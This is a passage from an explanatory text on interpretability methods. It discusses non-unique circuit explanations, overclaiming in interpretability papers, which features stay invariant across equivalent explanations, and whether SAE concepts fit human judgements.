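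A second response is to require more of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out. This could eliminate explanations that pass only because the tests were too narrow. It is unlikely to choose between two pathways that each work, since a complete explanation would include both.

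Researchers can also make weaker claims. If changing a group of units changes the output, they can say that the group is one way to control the behaviour and that others may exist. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example where a paper wrote "the circuit" after testing only one circuit.

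The third response is to interpret only what stays the same across the equivalent explanations. Joshi and colleagues argue that how precisely the features must be identified depends on the task. A linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of the features, if its weights are adjusted to match. Steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features. By this standard, the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied might support steering through their common subspace, but not claims about what each feature means.

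*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from the judgements of the person who will use the explanation. If enlarging a picture of an apple makes that person judge the apple larger, it must also raise the model's score for "size". How much the score rises is a convention, so any increasing rescaling of the score preserves the concept's meaning. The paper also requires the output to stay the same whenever all the concepts do.

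Joshi and colleagues object that invariances chosen to suit human concepts may hide structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no familiar name. This is a particular concern for SAEs, because one reason to train them without labels is to find concepts nobody thought to look for.
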